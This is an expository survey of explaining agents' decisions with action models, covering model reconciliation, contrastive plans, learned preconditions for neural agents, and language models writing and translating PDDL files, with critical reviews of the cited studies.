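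The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to a certain complexity, and from every state, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is less than ½. An agent that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance and reveal nothing, which is why the proof needs this limit. The error in the estimate is then at most

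√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

If p is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 100, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true probability. But this requires the agent to be nearly optimal for all goals with up to 201 parts. The language-model agent in MiniGrid, which reached the north-west of its small grid in 10% of runs, presumably falls far short of this.

Cifuentes explains how an agent could know the probabilities of a world it can't see. The goals refer to the real states, not to the agent's observations, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first move, it can do as well as possible by acting at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually take action a in state s often enough. The only skill it needs is to judge which of the two results is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false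 if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

The theorem also requires a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The wet-can world fails this condition because wet cans never become dry. Adding a towel to dry the cans and an occasional spill to wet them again would fix this.

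Even where the theorem applies, it recovers facts about the world, such as how often lifting a dry can works, rather than a list of what the agent can do. The tester must also be able to specify the states s and s′ to set the goals. If the tester cannot tell wet cans from dry ones, the theorem gives no way to discover that wetness matters.

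## Using action models to explain an agent's decisions

An action model can partly explain why an agent chose one course of action over another. In the delivery example, a user might ask why the agent loads the package before driving. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck, and only loading puts it there, so the plan would fail without loading. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), describes such answers as chains of causal links. A chain runs from the action, through the later preconditions it makes true, to the goal.

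Such a chain shows that an action has a purpose, but not that the plan is better than the one the user had in mind. The user may prefer another plan because they are mistaken about what the actions do, or because they can't work out in their head where their own plan would lead. The survey treats these as separate problems, and they need different explanations.

### Correcting the user's model

Model reconciliation is a method for users who are mistaken about the actions or the situation. The system compares its own model with the one it believes the user has, and looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan look best to the user. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, illustrate this with the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. To take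 a block from one place to another, the robot plans four steps:

pick up the block → tuck → move → put down the block

To a user who doesn't know about the balance problem, "tuck" looks like a wasted step. The two models differ in three places.

| | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | yes | no |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | yes | no |
| Tucking the arm also lowers the torso | yes | no |

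The system only has to mention the missing precondition in the top row. Once the user knows that moving requires a tucked arm, every plan they can think of includes "tuck", and none is shorter than the robot's. The user still knows nothing about the torso, but the robot's plan makes sense without that knowledge.

In general, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If R is the robot's model, U is the user's, and π is a cheapest plan in R, an explanation is a set of corrections E, all consistent with R, such that

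C(π, U + E) = C*(U + E)

The program searches for the smallest E by starting from the user's model and adding corrections one at a time. After each correction, it solves the planning problem again to check whether a better plan remains, which can be slow. On one blocks-world problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten. The explanations were often short, though. With ten differences, the blocks-world and rover problems needed between one and three corrections, while the Logistics problems needed at least four out of five.

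A short explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose the user learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still believes that tucking leaves the torso up. The robot's plan would then look impossible, because the user would expect it to need a separate "crouch" action. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define monotonic explanations, which no further true correction can undo. The smallest one for the Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

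That explanation doesn't tell the user that the arm must be tucked, however, so in their corrected model the robot could crouch instead and drive off with its arm out. This plan has four steps, the same as the robot's own, so the two tie for best in that model. A user who relied on the model to give the robot orders could tip it over. Corrections chosen to justify one plan are therefore a poor substitute for the full description of what moving requires.

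The method also needs to know what the user believes. If the system is unsure about some of those beliefs, it can look for corrections that work whichever beliefs the user holds, or ask the user. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* that the method also assumes the agent's model is correct and only the user's can contain mistakes. If the robot's map is out of date, reconciliation will pass the error on to a user whose own belief may have been correct.

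### Studies with a rescue robot

Sreedharan and colleagues tested model reconciliation in a simulated rescue, with a robot inside a damaged building and a person outside who has an old map. Rubble has blocked some paths, and others have opened up.

In one study, 22 people took the robot's role and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 of them to show that each plan worked and was the best available, and these people mostly corrected every difference between the maps, relevant or not. The other ten, who were also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the minimal explanation. So people can produce minimal explanations, but apparently don't unless someone asks. The study can't show whether people would choose to explain a plan by correcting someone's model, because the researchers told them to annotate the map. Some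 added other explanations anyway, such as comparing the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative.

In the other study, 27 people saw the robot's plans and judged whether each was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. No comparison group went without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

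In theory, a plan needs explaining when the user's own model contains a better one. But people didn't ask for an explanation in about 40% of the cases where their map showed a better route, and they did ask in about a third of the cases where it didn't. They presumably couldn't always find the best route on a map, even one they believed, and correcting their beliefs doesn't help with that.

All the corrections in these studies concerned the map. A correction like "this corridor is clear" is probably easier to understand than one about an action's effects, like "tucking the arm also lowers the torso", so the results are weaker evidence about corrections to preconditions and effects.

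*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of correction, presented as pictures or as text. The visual display draws each action as a box with its preconditions at the top and its effects at the bottom. Lines connect the action that makes a fact true to the action that needs it, and colours mark facts that are wrong or missing. In the Fetch example, the user would see that the line into "move" for the tucked arm is missing. On average, participants understood the explanations better with this display than with text. The display has the same structure as a STRIPS description, so the result suggests that this structure can be useful to people who would struggle with it in writing.

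### Trying out the user's alternative

Another way to answer "why not do it my way?" is to make a plan that does it the user's way and compare it with the original. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) begins with a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The most common type, with 75 examples, was why an action was in the plan. Another 35 were about why the plan used one action instead of another, and 17 were about why an action was missing.

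The researchers classified 151 of the questions as contrastive, or of the form "why A rather than B?". This count may be too high, because in the largest group B is just the absence of A, and almost any "why" question about an action could fit that description.

The system turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the PDDL model and runs the original planner again. It then checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side. Suppose the delivery domain has a second truck, t2, which starts at l2. The agent plans to deliver p1 from l1 to l2 with t1, and the user asks why it doesn't use t2. One way to force the change is to give the action load_truck(p1, t2, l1) an extra effect, used_t2, and add used_t2 to the goal.

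| Original plan | Plan with the user's constraint |
|---|---|
| | drive(t2, l2, l1) |
| load_truck(p1, t1, l1) | load_truck(p1, t2, l1) |
| drive(t1, l1, l2) | drive(t2, l1, l2) |
| unload_truck(p1, t1, l2) | unload_truck(p1, t2, l2) |

The user can see that t2 needs an extra trip to fetch the package. Unlike model reconciliation, this method doesn't require information about what the user believed, although the user and the system still need to use the same names for actions and objects. The user can then add another constraint and see the result.

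The explanation's usefulness depends on the exact constraint. If the user had asked only why t2 doesn't drive to l1, the planner could deliver the package with t1 and send t2 to l1 unnecessarily. That plan also has four steps, but the user would learn nothing from it about using t2 for the delivery. Krarup and colleagues leave to future work the problem of making the suggested action serve the goal.

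A test of the method's speed used 840 randomly generated questions about 12 competition problems. The planner failed to find a new plan within the time limit for 86 of the questions. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds, which is short enough for a conversation.

Some of the random questions led to better plans than the original. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing one action cut the plan's duration by about a third. In such cases, the correct answer to "why not B?" was that the planner had missed B. Comparing the two plans side by side can reveal this, whereas model reconciliation assumes that the system's plan is already the best.

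In a user study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to explore a plan for robots in a warehouse. Ten used the full system, which showed the original plan and an alternative side by side, highlighted the differences and gave the cost of each. The other ten saw the same kind of alternative, also side by side with the original, but without the highlights and costs.

| | Full system | Plain version |
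|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions asked | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Median satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 3 |

The difference in satisfaction was statistically significant, with a reported p-value of about 0.0000001, which is surprisingly small for 20 people. The p-value matches the reported test statistic only if the researchers treated each questionnaire answer as if it came from a different person, about 160 in all, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

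Both groups received contrastive explanations, so the study shows that people like highlights and costs, but it doesn't show that seeing an alternative plan helps. It measured whether people felt they understood the plan and didn't test their understanding. Several participants commented that they wanted reasons as well as comparisons. One wanted explanations "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

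### Finding the cause of a difference

A comparison shows how the two plans differ, but the user has to work out why. One way to find the cause is abstraction, which here means removing a detail from the problem and planning again. If the two plans then have the same cost, the detail was responsible for the difference. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether people also explain differences this way.

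In one of the study's tasks, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher and 20 from the depot straight to the butcher. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first, which takes 25 minutes of driving in total, but an unrefrigerated one has to visit the butcher first, which takes 35.

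If the meat couldn't spoil, both trucks could take the 25-minute route. The study measures this with a score for convergence:

convergence = 1 − (difference in cost without the detail / original difference) = 1 − 0/10 = 1

A score of 1 means that the detail accounts for the whole difference. A separate score measures how much removing the detail changes the cost of the original plan. Here it is 0, because the refrigerated truck takes the same route either way. An explanation with these two scores seems ideal, since it accounts for the whole difference without changing the original plan's cost.

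Twenty people wrote 160 explanations for eight such differences. The researchers judged that 123 explanations gave a cause and the other 37 only described what was different. They found at least one abstraction in 151 of the explanations. However, they counted any mention of a feature they could remove from the PDDL file as an abstraction, even if the person was only describing the plans. The count therefore shows that people refer to specific features of a problem, but not that they imagine the problem without those features.

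The researchers also expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did. In the rescue study, people gave minimal explanations only on request. Both results suggest that people often give longer explanations than a method that always looks for the shortest one would.

People's explanations were also often wrong. Of the 265 abstractions, 159 accounted for the whole difference, 58 for part of it and 48 for none. In a task about a satellite, for example, people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second camera. But the satellite could do this while doing other things, so it didn't delay the plan. A program that imitates human explanations should therefore copy their form but check whether they are correct, which it can do by removing the supposed cause and planning again.

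### Explaining an agent that has no symbolic model

The methods so far start from a PDDL model that the planner used, but a game-playing agent may have only a neural network or a simulator. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, argue for explaining such agents in PDDL too, after the fact. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* gives a reason for this, arguing that highlighted images and recorded movements would overload people if they were the only way to communicate.

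In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built a system that learns only the part of an action model it needs to answer one question. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player has to reach a key guarded by a rolling skull. The agent plans to jump over the skull. A user asks why it doesn't simply walk left, and the simulator shows that walking left would fail. The system then has to find a reason it can state in words the user knows.

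The method starts with a list of concepts, such as being on a ladder or having a skull to the left. For each concept, it uses examples to train a classifier, a program that decides whether the concept is true of a game state. The researchers chose ten concepts themselves for each screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. For two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they collected concepts from 13 students who had tried the game, left out a few they couldn't understand, and wrote scripts to find examples of the rest. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, but people who had to supply their own examples would probably provide fewer and less consistent ones.

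To find the missing precondition, the system lists every concept that was false when the action failed. Suppose the action was walking left, and the false concepts were "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The system then takes random walks from states near the plan and the user's alternative, trying the action in the states it reaches. If the player walks left successfully without being on a ladder or holding the key, neither can be a precondition. Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the system explains that the action failed because there was a skull on the left.

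If the user's alternative would work but cost more, the system looks for a concept that gives an action a high cost. It estimates that cost as the lowest it has seen for the action in any state where the concept is true. In a hypothetical version of the game where the player can attack the skull, the system could report that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. Because the estimate comes from samples, the true minimum could be lower if the system never sampled a lower-cost case.

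### How confident the system is

A single classifier mistake could eliminate the true precondition, as happened in some tests. The system therefore keeps a probability for each candidate precondition and drops a candidate only when its probability becomes very small.

A candidate gains support each time the action succeeds while the concept is true, but the amount depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept is true in a fraction q of all states and has an even chance of being a precondition at the start. If the classifier is perfect and the samples are independent, then after n successes, all with the concept true, the probability that it is a precondition is

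1 / (1 + qⁿ)

After ten successes, the probability that the action requires a concept is 99.9% if the concept is true half the time, but only about 53% if it is true 99% of the time. "No skull on the left" is true in most of the game, so seeing it hold during a successful move is weak evidence that the move requires it.

The system found the right precondition in all four *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, but its confidence was about 0.5 in three of them and 0.86 in the other. An operator can set a minimum confidence below which the system withholds an explanation. A minimum of 0.9 would have blocked all four correct explanations. In the Sokoban tests that involved costs, confidence was above 0.99.

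If the system eliminates every candidate, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient instead of giving the least bad answer. It could then ask the user for more concepts, perhaps after highlighting the part of the screen that seems to matter. This is an advantage over learners that assume the vocabulary is complete.

But the system won't detect every gap in the user's vocabulary. Take the robot that can't lift wet cans and a user with no word for "wet". If all the wet cans in the samples came from the fridge, "not from the fridge" would pass every test, and the system would give that as the precondition.

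### What users made of the explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues first asked students which of two explanations they found more useful. For failed actions, 19 out of 20 preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that named only the failed action. They rated the explanation's completeness at about 3.5 out of 5, and some wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked.

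For costly actions, the main text reports that 16 out of 20 people preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of each step's cost, but the appendix gives the number as 14. If 14 is right, the preference could easily be due to chance, since 20 people choosing at random would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

In another study, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, but nobody told them this rule. When they pushed too early, they had to start again. One group then read that the switch had to be on, while the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a trained agent's decision.

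| | Missing precondition | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The result isn't very surprising, because the sentence about the switch gives away the solution, while the map only highlights an area that includes the switch. The study does show that a precondition can be immediately useful to someone with no training in planning but, like the study of the Zelda-like game, not that preconditions are better than a plain hint from a person who knows the rules.

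### A true explanation may not be the agent's reason

The sentence about the switch explains a rule of the game, and it would be true even if the agent had never learned the rule or there were no agent. The researchers made the Sokoban plans in *Bridging the Gap* by playing the game themselves, and the system could still explain those plans. The system needs a simulator and two courses of action to compare, and it does not examine how anyone chose between them.

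An explanation drawn from an action model can be true without being a learned agent's reason for acting. Suppose an agent has memorised a series of key presses that wins *Montezuma's Revenge*, including a jump at the place where the skull usually is. The system would explain that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left. This is true, and jumping is the better choice. But the agent would jump even if someone removed the skull, which would surprise a user who had taken the explanation as the agent's reason.

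Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent's behaviour doesn't follow from its internal model, such explanations could lead people to trust the agent more than they should. They add that this matters less if people only want to know why one option is better than another, for instance when they are planning with the agent.

Explanations of a planner's decisions are closer to its reasons, since the planner used the preconditions to build the plan. But Chakraborti and colleagues note that most explanations in this field don't depend on the algorithm that produced the plan, because end users usually care more about the problem than about the search. Such explanations can therefore be wrong about why the planner passed over an alternative. It may have found two equally good plans and broken the tie arbitrarily, as LAO* did when it placed block A on C. Or it may never have considered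 the alternative, as with the stacked crates. In both cases, comparing the plans' costs would be accurate but wouldn't describe how the planner chose.

Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to do. A rescue commander choosing between two routes needs to know which is better, so a true statement about the map is enough. But to decide whether to send the robot into another building unsupervised, she needs to know what its choices depend on.

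A tester can check an explanation by changing only the fact it cites and watching whether the decision changes. If the explanation is that the agent jumped because of a skull, for example, the tester removes the skull. If the agent still jumps, the skull was not its reason. If it walks, its choice probably depends on the skull, although the test doesn't reveal how. The user studies by Sreedharan's and Krarup's groups measured preferences, satisfaction, judgements about plans and people's own success at a game. They didn't cover this question, because they never asked participants to predict what the agent would do next.

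*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, separates explanations of an agent's decisions from explanations of its algorithm and of its environment. In that division, the rule about the switch explains the environment. The overview's open questions include how to explain a plan with thousands of steps, when to offer an explanation, and how to account for an agent that changes its plan halfway through or encounters an event that its model doesn't cover. For the café robot, one such event would be a customer taking the can it was about to pick up. Baier and colleagues also observe that people are more likely to see agency in systems that make a series of decisions than in those that make only one. Users may therefore take a statement about costs as the agent's motive, even if the system that produced it only compared two plans.

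## Language models as writers and translators of planning models

People wrote most of the vocabularies, tests and PDDL files in the earlier examples, and users then had to interpret the results. Language models could reduce the work of both tasks by translating English into PDDL and PDDL back into English. An error in the English misleads only its readers, but an error in the PDDL can also cause planners to produce wrong results.

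### What can go wrong in a generated file

Syntax errors are the easiest to catch. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) found in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* that Meta's LLaMA models tended to write ":preconditions" where PDDL requires ":precondition". The extra letter is enough for a parser, the program that reads the file, to reject the action.

A missing precondition is harder to notice. Suppose a language model writes the delivery domain from a paragraph of English and leaves one condition out of load_truck, that the truck must be where the package is:

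```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - place)
  :precondition (at ?p ?l)
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

The file parses. Now let the truck start at l2 and the package at l1, with the goal of getting the package to l2. In reality the truck has to drive to l1, load, drive back and unload. With the faulty file, a planner finds a plan with two steps:

load_truck(p1, t1, l1) → unload_truck(p1, t1, l2)

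A language model may write a faulty domain file that allows a package to be delivered in two steps without the truck moving. A plan validator, which replays a plan step by step against a domain file, accepts this plan because it obeys the file. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, describe a system that chooses among 21 specialised routines, most of them for repairs, until a validator accepts a plan. The validator uses the domain file that the system itself wrote, so if that file allowed the two-step delivery, the validator would accept it and the system would stop making repairs.

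If the truck starts beside the package, the error may not show. The faulty file then allows two three-step plans, one that loads before driving and one that drives before loading. If the planner returns the plan that loads first, a tester will see a correct delivery.

Leaving a fact out of the problem file often prevents the planner from finding a valid plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a logistics problem that lacks the connection between two locations. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan, and this failure helps to locate the missing fact. A missing precondition instead allows plans that shouldn't exist, so the planner doesn't signal an error.

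An invented effect can rule out a plan that would work or allow one that would fail. If load_truck also deleted the truck's location, the truck could never drive away. If a description of the Zelda-like game listed getting the key as an effect of defeating Ganon, the planner's plan would leave out the trip to fetch it. A language model might well make that mistake, because monsters in many games drop useful items.

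| Mistake | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong syntax | ":preconditions" | The parser rejects the file |
| Unknown predicate | loaded(p1), which the domain doesn't define | A checker compares the file with the vocabulary |
| Extra precondition, or an effect that deletes too much | Loading deletes the truck's location | A plan that should work fails |
| Missing precondition, or an effect that adds too much | Loading works from a distance | A plan that should fail works |

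*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses some test plans that must reach the goal and others that must fail at a given step. For load_truck, a suitable test would put the truck at l2, try to load a package at l1, and require the first step to fail. Plans that should work can't reveal that load_truck is missing the condition that the truck and package be in the same place, because removing such a condition never makes a working plan fail. A passive learner that sees only records of successful actions has the same problem.

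### Exchanging plans between two models

If a correct model exists for comparison, plans can reveal errors in both directions. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, take a set of plans P from the correct model and a set P′ from the generated one, and compute

score = ½ × (share of P that works in the generated model + share of P′ that works in the correct model)

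In the example with the truck at l2, each set might contain only the shortest plan. The four-step plan then works in the faulty generated model, but the two-step plan fails in the correct model. The score is ½ × (1 + 0) = 50%, and the zero shows that the generated model is too permissive.

The researchers asked three language models to write the complete action models of eight domains from English descriptions. GPT-5-mini scored 54% on average without feedback. The best kind of feedback raised this to 72%, although the action models were still rarely perfect. The combination of methods that produced at least one perfect action model for every domain got a perfect score in only 34 of 160 attempts.

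One kind of feedback listed the known good plans that failed, and would not have exposed the missing condition in load_truck. Another used landmarks, which here are sets of actions; every correct plan must include at least one action from each set. Every correct plan for the truck at l2 includes driving to l1, so the two-step plan would fail this check. But the researchers computed both kinds of feedback from a correct model, which someone describing a new agent doesn't have.

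### From the 2025 evaluation to the 2026 results

Vyas and colleagues tested twenty models from seven companies, all from 2024 or earlier, without showing them worked examples. Most could write a usable action from an English instruction, but they were noticeably worse at writing one equivalent to the correct action. The LLaMA models did very badly at writing actions because of syntax errors, yet LLaMA-3.1-405B was the best at writing problem files. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of problem files that parsed, but was among the worst at describing the intended problem.

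For problem files, the researchers used 13,203 examples from *Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model is given the domain file and has to write the objects, starting state and goal. The benchmark software turns the generated problem and a reference problem into graphs and checks whether they are equivalent, so different object names don't matter. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues ran newer models on a much smaller sample. The table shows results for first attempts without worked examples.

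| Model | Problems tested | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, best of the twenty | 13,203 | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 97% |

The samples and prompts differ, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain all of it. The improvement also depends on using a strong model, as the result for GPT-4.1-mini shows. But Planetarium covers only three well-known domains and doesn't test whether a model can write a precondition, so a high score doesn't show that a model would have written load_truck correctly.

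On problems with numbers and durations, the system that Rosa and colleagues built around GPT-5.5 accepted 98% of the final files. To be accepted, a file had to parse, use the domain's vocabulary, yield a valid plan and pass a check in which another language model compared it with the English. Only 7% of the files exactly matched the reference, ignoring object names, but a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly, so the true accuracy is presumably between the two figures. The researchers reviewed 24 of the language model's checks by hand and agreed with only 13, so its approval is weak evidence that a file is faithful to the English.

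*Text2World*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can write the domain file itself. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Text2World* checks the syntax of the generated file and compares its parts with a reference, but does not run any plans to see if they work. *Text2World* also supplies descriptions of the predicates.

Laule and colleagues' PDDLCoder generates predicates, preconditions and effects from a short description of the task and the names of the actions. A simulator with the correct rules then runs the resulting plan. Using DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems in four domains set aside for testing. The same language model solved 79 when it wrote the plans directly, but that approach leaves no PDDL description to inspect. DeepSeek v4 Flash had also written most of the English problem descriptions, which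 may have made them easier for it to interpret.

In one of the four domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The English description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another ring, and the generated files often allowed it to. PDDLCoder therefore uses a second language-model agent to read the plan and the English description, but not the PDDL, and look for impossible steps. Without this agent, the success rate for the rings fell from 93% to 40%. Across all four domains, the number of problems that ended with a file that parsed but a plan that failed in the simulator rose from 9 to 28, out of 106.

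Even a working plan doesn't show that the whole file is correct, as with the faulty door descriptions that PDDLego+ wrote.

### Filling gaps with common sense

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested how well language models can repair domain files. They used 12 competition domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. They measured F1, which combines the share of proposed changes that are right with the share of needed changes that are found. GLM 5.2, an open model from June 2026, scored 0.87 with high reasoning effort. A conventional program that looks for the smallest set of changes consistent with the test plans scored 0.49.

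GLM 5.2 achieved this score without seeing the test plans. The researchers prompted it to infer from the names of actions and predicates what each action should do. McDermott objected that readers assume too much from a name like "load", but those assumptions help recover what a file's writer probably meant. The researchers left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading.

The repaired files passed only 82% of the test plans on average, and the best result from a model that saw the tests was 92%. The conventional program's repairs pass every test by construction, but they may not be the changes the author would have made. Using a language model to choose among repairs that pass every test seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches.

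Sometimes a domain's vocabulary can't express a request. A customer might ask the delivery agent to keep a fragile package upright, but the delivery domain has no predicates for "fragile" or "upright". Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested language models on 90 goals, half of which the supplied domains couldn't express. Colleagues at their company wrote the goals, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files.

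Six models from 2025 each answered between 92% and 96% of the requests correctly. Together they wrote a PDDL goal for an inexpressible request 18 times and refused an expressible one 9 times. The first mistake is probably worse, because the planner may then solve a different task without the user noticing. The models made this mistake much more often with an earlier prompt, and the researchers reduced it by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. They didn't check whether the models gave the right reasons when they refused.

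People can correct generated files too. This approach goes back to Guan and colleagues (2023), who used automatic checks and human corrections to improve action models written by a language model. But the person correcting a file has to understand it, so someone who can't read PDDL needs a translation.

### From PDDL to words

A language model can translate PDDL into more natural English than the templates in the study of the Zelda-like game, but it can add or drop a condition.

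In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-5 to translate five PDDL domains into English and checked the translations by hand. In a domain about assigning work to servers, for example, one condition became the requirement that a server's "current load must be strictly less than its capacity". The researchers needed the translations for an experiment on planning and didn't measure how accurate or readable they were.

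The "planning claims" in the title come from research papers, not from agents describing their own abilities. The claims are that various prompting methods and agent designs provide skills like keeping track of constraints, correcting mistakes and recognising impossible goals. The researchers tested six prompting methods and three agent designs on 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The systems saw only the English version of each task, while a validator checked every action against the hidden PDDL. With a prompting method, the model wrote a complete plan at once. Agents acted one step at a time and could inspect the state between steps, but a single impossible action ended the attempt.

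| | Complete plan | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on the 40 solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40% |
| Failures on solvable tasks due to an action with an unmet precondition | 89% | 84% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |

An agent acting step by step could always make a complete plan first and then carry it out, so the environment doesn't explain the lower success rate. The agents checked the current state before only about 7% of their actions. None of the differences between prompting methods, or between agent designs, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although with 40 solvable tasks only large differences could have been significant.

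The four models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were old by October 2026. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because the methods they were testing date from before it was common. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models, but they do show that a reader can have every precondition in plain English and still fail to apply them. The study didn't include people, who might do better or worse.

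One way to check a translation is to turn it back into PDDL and compare the result with the original. Rosa and colleagues in effect did this for one set of problems, because templates had produced the English from existing PDDL files. GPT-5.5 recovered an equivalent problem file in all 58 cases on the first attempt, so the English had kept the necessary information. This check can still miss a misleading sentence, because a language model that knows PDDL's conventions would turn an English "if" back into a precondition even if a human reader wouldn't take it to mean "only if".

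### Why the factory can't do it

A user may want answers to particular questions instead of a translation of the whole file. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built a system that answers questions about a modular factory in their laboratory. The system uses an ontology (a structured store of concepts and relations) instead of PDDL to record each machine's capabilities, with their inputs, outputs and limits. A solver determines whether any sequence of capabilities meets a request, while language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) interpret the user's question and put the answer into English.

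If a request is impossible, the solver returns a minimal set of constraints that can't all be true. In one test, this led to two explanations. The requested depth of 2 mm was outside the drilling module's range of 5 to 10 mm, and the request was for station 15, but the available capability had station 3. The system then proposed changes, such as changing the depth to 5 mm, and asked the user to approve them before trying again.

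The system relies on the solver to recognise when something is impossible, which the language models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study rarely managed. Its language model can still propose the wrong remedy. In two of five repetitions of the same test, it proposed setting the destination of the transport step to station 3, where the transport started, instead of station 7, which the conveyor could reach. This removed the conflict between the constraints, but the solver left out the transport step, so its plan was valid but didn't move the product as the user had asked.

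The researchers tried 23 cases and judged the answers themselves. The system fully answered nine of ten questions about capabilities, explained all four possible plans correctly, and gave fully satisfactory explanations for three of four impossible requests. In the other five cases, it had to change the ontology until a plan existed, and it succeeded every time. But success meant only that the system had made the change and the solver had found a plan, so a change that no longer served the purpose of the request could still count. User approval protects against this only if users notice what a proposed change would do. The study did not include non-experts, who are the most likely to miss it.

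### A description from text and a description from tests

The factory's ontology records what engineers believe about the machines, just as a PDDL file written from a manual records what the manual's author believed. If the drilling module wears out and can no longer drill to 5 mm, the system will keep proposing that depth until someone reports the problem. In one test, the system could not detect by itself that the conveyor was defective, but once a user reported the fault, it removed the conveyor's capability from the ontology and planned without it.

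A language model that uses common sense to revise a description can make it less accurate for an unusual agent. If a description recorded that the MiniGrid agent fails to pick up a nearby key, a language model asked to repair it might well remove this odd condition as a mistake. An agent that checks plans for impossible steps would also not flag a step that involves picking up a nearby key.

A draft written from text could still save a tester some work by providing claims to check. A language model could also suggest conditions that the author may have taken for granted, such as that the truck has to be where the package is. It might propose words that the user's vocabulary lacks, such as "wet" for the cans that a robot can't lift. Someone would still need a way to tell wet cans from dry ones before checking whether wetness was the reason.
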